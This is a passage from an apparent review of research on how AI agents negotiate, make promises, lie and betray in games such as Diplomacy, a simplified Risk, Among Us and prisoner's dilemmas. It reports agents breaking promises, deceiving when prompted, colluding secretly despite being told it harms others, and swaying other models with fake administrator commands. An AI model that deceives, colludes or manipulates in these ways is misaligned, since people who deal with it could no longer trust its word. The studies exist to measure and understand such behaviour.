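The writer Gwern, whom *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes at length, raised a more serious problem for the designers' defence. He argued that "Honesty is a system-level property", so parts that are each honest can combine into a system that deceives. He suspected that training might have favoured honest statements that happened to create opportunities for betrayal. Self-play involved no messages, so training is an unlikely source of such a bias. The strategic filter is a more plausible source, because it selected messages for their expected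 effect on the recipient, and Cicero benefits when a partner trusts it and leaves a border undefended.

Cicero was "largely honest" if the phrase means only that its messages about the current turn usually matched its plan at the time. But a partner needs to know what orders Cicero will finally submit, and the design did little to guarantee that those orders would match its messages.

### Comparing messages with orders

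Park and colleagues looked for examples, which cannot show how often Cicero broke its word or whether people did so more often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured both. In 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, with 69 seats held by humans and 99 by Cicero. Unlike players in Meta's league, these players knew there would be bots. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned orders. They also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

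To compare messages with orders, the researchers translated the messages into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation that records who is to do what. Annotators first worked through 8,878 passages from human games. About half contained no move at all, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Most of the others left something out, such as the type of unit, which the annotators had to infer from the board. The researchers then trained software to do the same translation.

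Suppose England suggests that Germany move its fleet to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany's final orders don't include that move, the software counts a broken commitment. If Germany does move to Sweden but had entered a different order before the talks, the software counts successful persuasion by England. The researchers used Cicero's logged intents as the orders it had planned before the talks.

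| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Per message, human players broke commitments to other people about twice as often as Cicero did. They were also about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Both attempted persuasion in about 8% of messages.

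The figures for broken commitments are rough. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 51% of the messages the software had flagged were real cases, and it had missed 29% of the real ones. The percentages are shares of all messages, including those that promised nothing. Cicero may have kept a larger share of its promises than people did, or it may just have made fewer promises per message.

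The software also looked back only one message and compared it with orders for specific moves. It could not detect a betrayed alliance, and it would probably have missed the demilitarised zone and the conditional promise about the North Sea. Park and colleagues' examples are therefore consistent with the low rates in the table. Cicero may have been fairly reliable about its next move and much less reliable about longer commitments.

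Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were unreliable: in messages between people, they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that senders admitted to.

By their own account, people also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, and people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. As a share of the messages people sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people, which is still a clear difference.

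By the end of a game, players could identify the bots fairly well, with an F-score of 0.81 (1 is perfect). This may have made Cicero less persuasive, since players who recognised it as a bot could have discounted its proposals regardless of how well it presented them. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a lack of skill.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) takes a model that Cicero used to evaluate positions and applies it to other players' proposals, to flag those that are likely to be deceptive.

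### Planning or talk

Meta AI attributed much of Cicero's success to language and said that people often preferred working with it to working with other humans. Later evidence suggests that planning mattered more than language.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally. In others, only their messages about moves got through. In others still, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The best of these conditions added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, but the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, a co-author, told USC Viterbi that Cicero was good because it had seen a lot of Diplomacy and knew what moves to make, and that it did not react much to what others said.

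Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. It held 59% of the seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The final supply centre counts are more informative. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0. As Italy, which needs careful coordination, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

Meta's own tests with software opponents give a more mixed picture. Each score below is for one agent playing against six copies of another.

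| One agent | Against six Ciceros | Against six imitation agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 14.3% | 32.0% |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Cicero, with score estimates learned only from human games | 8.2% | 25.8% |
| Imitation agent | 4.5% | 14.3% |

Against other Ciceros, Cicero did worse without its score estimates from self-play than without language. Against agents that imitated people, it did far worse without language. But these agents responded mainly to the number of messages, regardless of content. Cicero did slightly better against them when its messages were no longer based on intents, and sending more messages raised its score from 32.0% to 50.4%. Brown and colleagues conclude that such opponents are a poor test of dialogue.

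The league games provide better evidence that talking helped Cicero coordinate with other players. Its final orders included an average of 2.6 support moves per game that matched what the other player did, compared with 2.1 in the orders it would have given before any talk that turn. The human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero still coordinated less well than the people it was beating.

Diplodocus had scored about as well against people in no-press games. The players and rules differed, so this does not prove that Cicero's messages added nothing. A silent player would probably have done badly in a game where everyone else was making deals. Most likely, language let Cicero take part in those deals, while its advantage over people came from planning. Neither team tested this directly by having a silent Cicero play against people.

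Later agents often drop the separate planner. Drabent's lecture *Beyond Zero-Sum* contrasts Cicero with Richelieu, a 2024 agent in which a large language model does the planning itself, reviews its past games and stores the lessons as text. Richelieu's win rate was about 0.7% higher than Cicero's, but its developers did not test it against people. Such an agent has no separate list of intended orders behind each message, so it is harder to tell whether a broken promise was a lie or a change of plan.

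## Alliances and betrayal in games among language models

General-purpose language models can play Diplomacy and similar games from a written description of the rules and the position. They have no separate planner and no training on past games, so their alliances and betrayals come from their general training and their instructions.

With three or more players, talk can also determine who is left out. Suppose three players can divide 100 points by majority vote. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the other two a better deal, so a non-binding alliance is never stable. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) proposed negotiation games with several parties as a test for language models, partly because of concern that rogue parties might exploit agents that negotiate for people.

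### Diplomacy as text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that lets any language model play press Diplomacy. The software gives the model a few lines on each territory, listing who holds it, which units are there, what borders it, and the shortest paths to the nearest foreign units and supply centres. For example, the entry for Venice shows Italy that there is an Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste. The model also receives the orders from earlier turns, its own goals, a private diary, and its current rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

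Each turn begins with three rounds of private or public messages. The model then summarises its agreements and whether it intends to keep them, updates its ratings, and writes its orders. If it keeps producing invalid orders, the software makes its units hold their positions.

Each model in the main comparison played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score is the number of years survived plus the supply centres held at the end, plus the years remaining if the model won. If years count from 1900, which fits the reported scores, a model that survives to 1925 with ten centres and no win scores 35.

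| Model playing France | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the ranges of the leading models overlap. o3 and Kimi-K2 scored almost the same when players could exchange messages. The other powers rated o3 more warmly than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its friends, so they ran the same comparison without messages, and o3 led by 3.1 points. This result is consistent with their explanation, but also with messages having helped Kimi-K2 rather than held o3 back.

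### Promises compared with orders

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability using two instances of GPT-4o as judges. One picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. The other compared each promise with the orders France gave immediately afterwards. Across eight games per model, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2% on average) and Kimi-K2 the largest (51.2%).

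| Promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Protect or not attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support another power | 65.8% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that the models understood the strategic downsides of their promises and broke the most restrictive ones. Another possible explanation is that promises of neutrality were easier to keep than promises of support. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving its units where they are, and many models ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order. The prompt listed the ways a model could support its own units, but told it to work out how to support other players'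 units. Between 6% and 14% of all orders were invalid, so some of these broken promises were probably mistakes.

The judge's instructions also defined phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as commitments. If France proposed a joint attack and dropped the idea after Germany refused, the software could record a broken promise. The reliability check compared GPT-4o with itself at three settings. The three sets of judgments agreed on 84% of messages, which shows moderate consistency but not accuracy.

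These rates count broken promises, including any that the models meant to keep when they made them. The models recorded in their summaries whether they meant to keep their agreements, which might have helped to identify the lies, but the second judge saw only the promises and the orders.

It is hard to tell whether an agent planned a betrayal when it made an offer or decided on it later. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw two armies or face war, and Italy complied. About a year and a half later in the game, France moved an army from Tuscany into Rome and wrote in its diary that the move "disrupts Italy's southern holdings". The betrayal was deliberate by then, but the quoted parts of the diary do not show that France had already planned it when it made the offer.

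In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Russia took the city, then attacked Ankara and eliminated Turkey by the end of 1905. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. The two games involved different countries and positions, so they illustrate this idea but don't establish it.

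### Which words win allies

The same team tested whether a single turn of talks could soften a hostile alliance. They set up a position in which six powers, all played by Mistral-Small, regarded the seventh as an enemy. They then told the seventh to use reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command that told the reader to obey. They ran 20 trials of each method with each persuading model and counted any improvement on "enemy" as a success.

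Lies and apologies worked more often than reason, empathy or fairness. The paper gives success rates of 31% for fake commands and 11% for lies, although one caption describes the fake commands as only about as successful as the best other method. The fake commands shifted the ratings more than twice as far. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved very little without the fake command.

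The experiment recorded only how the six powers rated the persuader, and a power that raises its rating of the persuader from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may still attack. All six powers were also copies of one small model, which may be unusually easy to fool.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied what goes with success when people play. They labelled the messages in 4,000 human games for eight tactics:

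- discussing moves
- passing on information about third players
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologising
- sharing personal thoughts
- paying compliments
- offering reassurance

A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages, and three of the researchers labelled 128 of them by hand to check its work. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. The three researchers averaged 0.68 among themselves. The model reached moderate agreement with them, which was better than paid crowd workers had managed. It was most reliable on apologies and compliments and least on personal thoughts.

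Players gained more supply centres in years when they used any of the eight tactics, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, followed by building rapport. Because talkative players use more of every tactic, Li and colleagues also controlled for message length. Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, but reassurance and sharing information were then associated with worse results.

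Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly at five and six centres. Skilled negotiation may not have caused their success, though, because more people probably want to negotiate with a player who has promising prospects.

The researchers then gave three models 1,000 moments from human games and had them write the next message. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral (24 billion parameters). Magistral came closest to human style, and the DeepSeek-trained version was furthest from it. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people, and they rarely hedged or joked. Further training on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players had improved their position brought all three closer to the human pattern.

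None of these models played a game, so it is unknown whether a more human style would help them win. Reassurance and personal thoughts were among the tactics negatively associated with success after the correction for length, so a model that uses them less than people do may be no less likely to win.

### People and models in the same game

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of the board game Risk, intended to depend less on calculation than Diplomacy. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions that do not border each other. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, but the game does not enforce any deals they make. A player can also show good faith by giving up troops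 and placing them on an opponent's territory.

Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in all four seats, using a mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. They separately tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players.

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
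|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Talks that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Talks with deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People walked away more often and hardly ever promised troops, although they received slightly more promises of troops than the models did. (The paper's introduction and full results give people's deal rate as 73.5%, but one passage has 83.5%.) People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the mixed models could easily be due to chance. The paper's summary leaves out this distinction and describes people as significantly less reliable than the models.

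To measure deception, GPT-5.2 read each conversation and the private reasons of the player that started it, then judged whether that player had lied, deliberately misled the other side or hidden important intentions in bad faith. This method comes closer to detecting lies than comparing players' words with their moves, but it also counts concealment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the mixed models but kept more of its agreements. This is possible because a player can honour a non-aggression pact while hiding that it needs the same region as its partner. An audit that checked only for broken promises would have rated Gemini 3.1 Pro the most trustworthy of the three groups.

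O'Neill and colleagues next ran games from 162 starting positions, changing the conditions for one player at a time and using unmodified models for the other players.

| Change for one player | Games won | Talks with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | | |
| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Propose more favourable deals | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
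| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

A player that could not negotiate won little more than half as often, which is direct evidence that talk matters in this game. A player with only one partner had a smaller drop, which could be due to chance.

A single sentence encouraging deception quadrupled the deception rate and raised the win rate by about half. The share of agreements kept fell by only eight percentage points, which suggests that most of the added deception took forms other than breaking deals. But the player told to ask for troops did nearly as well with hardly any extra deception. The gains came entirely against other language models, which accept most offers, and the people in the first experiment might have been harder to exploit.

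### Bluffs, diversions and backstabs

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini compete for up to 40 turns. Each agent built up clean industry, polluting industry and military force, and could attack its neighbours in a network to steal their industry. Pollution and excess military force used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers also falsely told the agents that clean industry could restore the biosphere.

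In most versions, each agent told its neighbours every turn whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. By the study's definition, 44% of declarations were dishonest when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% were dishonest when it said that lying was allowed.

The study distinguishes three kinds of dishonest declaration. In a bluff, an agent announces an attack and then attacks nobody. In a diversion, it names one target and attacks another. In a backstab, it declares peace and then attacks. Allowing agents to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations and raised bluffs only modestly. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

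Some of these were probably not lies. Suppose an agent with five military units announces an attack on a neighbour that has three, and the neighbour builds three more before the next turn. The attack can no longer succeed, so an honest agent would call it off, but the study would count the announcement as a bluff. An agent might also call off an attack because other agents have weakened it or eliminated its target. Bhandary and colleagues deliberately relied on the agents' behaviour instead of their private reasoning, so they cannot tell a false declaration from a change of plan.

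The effect of permission is better evidence of intent. Changing circumstances alone are unlikely to explain a 21-point rise in mismatches when only one part of the prompt changed. Some of the additional mismatches were probably deliberate, but the agents may also have taken the permission to mean that declarations did not matter and stopped trying to be consistent. Recording each agent's private plan when it made its declaration would help settle the question, as Cicero's logged plans did.

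The low rate of backstabs is also less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all declarations, including threats. It therefore depends on how often agents declared peace, as well as how often those declarations were false.

The declarations still changed the results. The biosphere collapsed in 40% of runs without declarations and 7% of runs with them. But the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks became slightly more common. If the declarations had been pure babble, hearing them should have had no effect on neighbours. Having to announce a plan may also have made the agents think a turn ahead, which would have changed their behaviour even if nobody had read the announcements.

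Models can also deceive without making a clearly false statement. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the crew without being voted out. Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% left out important facts. The rest could not be classified. Vague statements were more common in games with more ejections, but no form of deception reliably predicted who won.

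Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain falsehoods more than ambiguity. But the published categories do not include honest vagueness, so an agent that was vague only because it had lost track of events could also have been counted as deceptive.

### Deals that the software carries out

In all these games, an agreement takes effect only if the players act on it. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), software carries out the agreements instead. Six simulated countries negotiate once a year for five years over tariffs and shares of each other's imports. When two countries sign a deal, the software converts it into a fixed form that states the parties, product, direction of trade, size and duration. It rejects impossible terms and applies the rest automatically, so a country cannot sign a valid deal and then ignore it.

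A deal between two countries also affects the others. Suppose a country buys 20% of its machinery from A, 50% from B and 30% from C, then signs a deal that gives A 40%. The software shrinks the other shares in proportion, to 37.5% for B and 22.5% for C.

Even after signing a deal, a country may deliver less than it agreed to. If country A can export only 90 units but has orders for 80 and 40, it delivers 60 and 30 when both buyers have equal priority. The researchers therefore judge agents by an index of each country's growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and success in meeting its trade targets.

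| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| Adaptive agent | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues argue that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals. Their results only partly support this. Both measures rank the five agents in the same order, but the gaps between agents differ in size. The adaptive agent reached only slightly more agreements than the agent with memory, yet its index was 8.6 points higher.

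The adaptive agent records the outcome of each deal, keeps a profile of every partner and writes itself advice for later negotiations, while its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, stays the same. Over 20 successive games, the agent's index rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version with the same tools that kept nothing between games reached 65.2, so keeping lessons between games added 8 points. The agent faced the same type of opponent with the same countries in every game, and some of what it learned may apply only to them.

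Its profiles also rate a partner as less reliable when a delivery falls short, whatever the partner said. That is sensible for choosing suppliers, but the partner may have negotiated honestly and then run out of capacity.

### How rules and prompts invite betrayal

The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and players expect it. Duffy and colleagues also gave their models the goal of "world domination" and told them to expand aggressively. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the prompt called the tool for opening a conversation "collude" and stated that deals were non-binding and that only one player could win. The models' training data probably also includes many accounts of similar games in which a clever player betrays an ally at the right moment. Some of the models' betrayals may therefore come from playing the expected role, and the betrayal rates in these games don't necessarily apply to a purchasing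 agent that will need the same supplier next month.

Changes in wording had large effects on play in general. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy prompts to discourage passive orders, telling models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten, up from three. A betrayal rate measured under one prompt therefore reflects the combination of model, prompt and game. None of these studies repeated its game with the same payoffs and a neutral story, which would help to separate these influences.

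O'Neill and colleagues interpret the influence of the setting differently, arguing that a harmless-looking game was enough to bring out deception that the models would have refused if asked for it directly. If so, testing models only with direct requests will miss some of what they do when they compete.

Telling agents that collusion is unfair and harmful may not be enough to prevent it. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents tools for colluding secretly in a bluffing game and a game about managing a shared resource, and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still accepted them when they gave an advantage.

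## Experiments that give or deny agents a message channel

Several teams have run the same game with the same agents, once with a message channel and once without, to find out what messages contribute. Most of these experiments use games with only a few possible moves, which makes it much easier to see whether talk changed anything but reveals little about persuasion over a complicated deal.

### One word in a stag hunt

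Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four language models play a stag hunt for three rounds. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. In one version, every agent first broadcast a single word to the group.

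| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

Hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If each of them hunts stag independently with probability q, then q³ must exceed 0.3, so q must be above about 67%. Moderate doubt about each partner is therefore enough to make hare the better choice. One word can remove that doubt, and, as in the two-player stag hunt described earlier, nobody has a reason to mislead the others. The agents quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well because they did not name a move.

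The paper calls this experiment a pilot and does not state how many games it included. The 30 trials per condition it mentions are from a separate experiment on training. Only the agents that could send a word were told that their message should "help you coordinate with others" and were asked, before they moved, whether the words they had received signalled an intent to cooperate. These hints may explain part of the rise from 0%.

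The pairs of models from the same family cooperated about half the time without messages, perhaps because similar training gives models similar habits. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a related finding that agents without a message channel are more likely to settle on the same option if their models belong to the same family.

### More cooperation, lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public-goods game. Each of the four agents received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each one it contributed. After seeing the contributions, any agent could spend a token to take three from another.

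Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. If everyone had kept their tokens and punished nobody, each agent would have finished with 200. Under the game's rules, contributions at these rates should have given each agent about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them, before any punishment. Punishment must therefore have reduced the average payoff by roughly 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

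At a multiplier of 4, messages increased contributions from 55% to 100%. But a contributor then gets its whole token back, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. In the same version, messages increased contributions from 0% to 100% in a group of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview). The reported payoff of 480 tokens at full contribution is hard to explain, since ten such rounds should yield 800 unless the agents kept punishing each other.

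### Agents that alternated in silence

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari ran a much larger comparison, with 19,200 pairings of small open models. Four models played four games, each described in six ways, such as a business deal or a social situation. For each combination, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without. Every game lasted ten rounds, though the agents did not know this. In games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence per round and saw the other's sentence before choosing move A or B.

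Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. This switching rate fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. The rate without messages is surprisingly high, because an agent that picks one of two moves with a fixed probability p, independently in every round, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 50%. A higher rate means that the agent tends to alternate.

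| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their move at every opportunity. They did so even in a game called Harmony, where one move, A, is best whatever the other player does. In 591 of 600 Harmony pairs, both Qwen agents switched moves every round. Most of these pairs switched in step, alternating between the best and worst joint outcomes.

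Reciprocity cannot explain this pattern, because two agents that copy each other's last move will never switch if they start with the same move, and will alternate out of step if they start with different ones. The models may have avoided repeating their latest output. Lorè and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Testing it would have required changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds.

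Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five. All five reversals involved social or team descriptions:

- Falcon in Harmony and in Snowdrift, both described as social situations. (Snowdrift resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating alone is better than mutual defection.)
- Gemma in Harmony and in the stag hunt, both described as social situations.
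- Gemma in the stag hunt, described as a team activity.

Four of the five occurred in Harmony or the stag hunt, where Falcon and Gemma switched fairly rarely without messages. Messages could therefore reduce instability only slightly in those games, but could increase it more.

### The message or the extra text

A message also puts more text in front of the model, and that alone could affect its behaviour. Lorè and colleagues therefore replayed decisions from the games with messages, changing only the text just before the choice. If p and p′ are the probabilities of choosing A in two successive rounds, the chance that the two choices differ is

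p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′ = (p′ − p)² + p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)

The first term on the right measures how far the agent's preference moved between rounds. The other two measure how uncertain the agent was within each round.

For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this chance by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four unrelated facts, beginning with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points when presented in the prompt as extra text, but raised it by 8.2 points when presented as the partner's message. Qwen therefore responded to the message's content, but irrelevant text could produce more than half of the reduction. For Falcon, the unrelated facts had about the same effect as a real message.

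Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points over whole games, but its partner's latest message had no clear immediate effect in the replays. Granite probably became more stable gradually, because of earlier messages or its own statements about what it would do.

### What the stag hunt result means for Aumann's argument

The stag hunt in this study used these payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
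|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Play B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents played A in 82.5% of rounds with messages, compared with 55.9% without, although Aumann's argument, described earlier, implies that a promise to play A should carry no information. A player who intends to play B would make the same promise, because it gets 3 if the other plays A and only 1 otherwise.

Almost all of this rise came from the two models that alternated between moves when they couldn't send messages. Qwen's share of A moves went from 48% to 92%, and Granite's from 57% to 86%. Falcon and Gemma already played A about 87% and 91% of the time without messages, and adding them made no detectable difference. Qwen's share rose just as much in Harmony, from 50% to 94%, although players in that game don't need to trust each other. The messages therefore probably worked in the stag hunt mainly by stopping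 the alternation.

The game is also less risky than Aumann's. Playing A is the better choice when the other player has more than a one-third chance of playing A, compared with seven eighths in Aumann's version. A player who learned nothing from the message and thought the other was equally likely to play A or not should still have played A. Repeated play gave the agents another reason to keep their promises, since a partner could respond in the next round. A proper test of Aumann's argument would need his payoffs, a single round, and models that behave steadily without messages.

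### When people can talk to the model

Talk seems to have worked differently in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with 234 people. One chat with GPT-5.2 before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. In every condition, including the one without chat, the model opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so the chat probably worked by changing what people expected from the model.

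Some participants instead chatted with another person before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, but the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. The most common strategy against a person was to copy the partner's last move (40%), while the most common against the model was to cooperate unconditionally (also 40%). This difference is uncertain because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so many of the apparently unconditional cooperators may never have had a reason to retaliate.

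### Measuring what a message reveals

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Gemma 3 12B hidden personas to test how messages affect play when one side wants to mislead. The neutral persona tried to maximise its own payoff, the benevolent one was told not to deceive or exploit others, and the deceptive one was told to mislead others for its own benefit. Each pairing of personas played 15 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with messages and 15 without. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the software reversed 10% of moves at random, so a defection could be an accident. In games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read it before the next round.

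The researchers measured how much this sentence revealed about the sender's next move, beyond what the latest moves already revealed. Uncertainty about a choice between two moves, one of which has probability p, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This uncertainty equals 1 bit when both moves are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information in a message is the average amount by which it reduces the uncertainty. For example, a message that changes the odds from 50–50 to 89–11 carries half a bit, while one that changes them only to 58–42 carries about 0.02 bits.

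These happen to be close to the experiment's figures. Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits, those from neutral agents 0.49, and those from deceptive agents 0.02.

The measure captures how useful a message is for predicting the sender's next move, not how honest it is. A liar that always announced the opposite of its next move could score highly, because its partner could reverse every announcement. An agent that always defected and admitted it would score zero, because its next move was certain anyway. The deceptive agents defected most of the time, so their low score partly reflects how predictable they were.

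The rate of broken promises is easier to interpret. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1%, and benevolent agents broke none.

### Why the deceiver lost in one game and gained in the other

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was worth 3 points per round and mutual defection 1. The deceptive persona earned less than the others against every kind of partner.

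| Average points per round | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |

An agent that reads "I will cooperate" and then sees its partner defect can refuse to cooperate with that partner. Honest agents benefited from messages because they could explain accidental defections and propose a fresh start. With messages, neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9% to 22%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also simulated a population in which personas that earned more than average became more common. The deceptive persona died out when agents could send messages, but without messages a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the simulations.

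Their public-goods game had four players. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it level. Too much waste reduced the supply of apples. The harvesters divided the apples equally, and the cleaners got none.

The next table shows average points per round when one newcomer joined three benevolent agents.

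| Newcomer | Its payoff in silence | Its payoff with messages | Each host in silence | Each host with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

Without messages, the neutral newcomer benefited from its hosts' cleaning about as much as the deceptive one did. With messages, the neutral newcomer lost that advantage, while the deceptive newcomer's payoff almost doubled. The deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the other agents in its group cleaned more often with messages than without (71–78% versus 62–63% of the time). Their extra cleaning increased the total supply of apples, but the deceiver took more than the increase.

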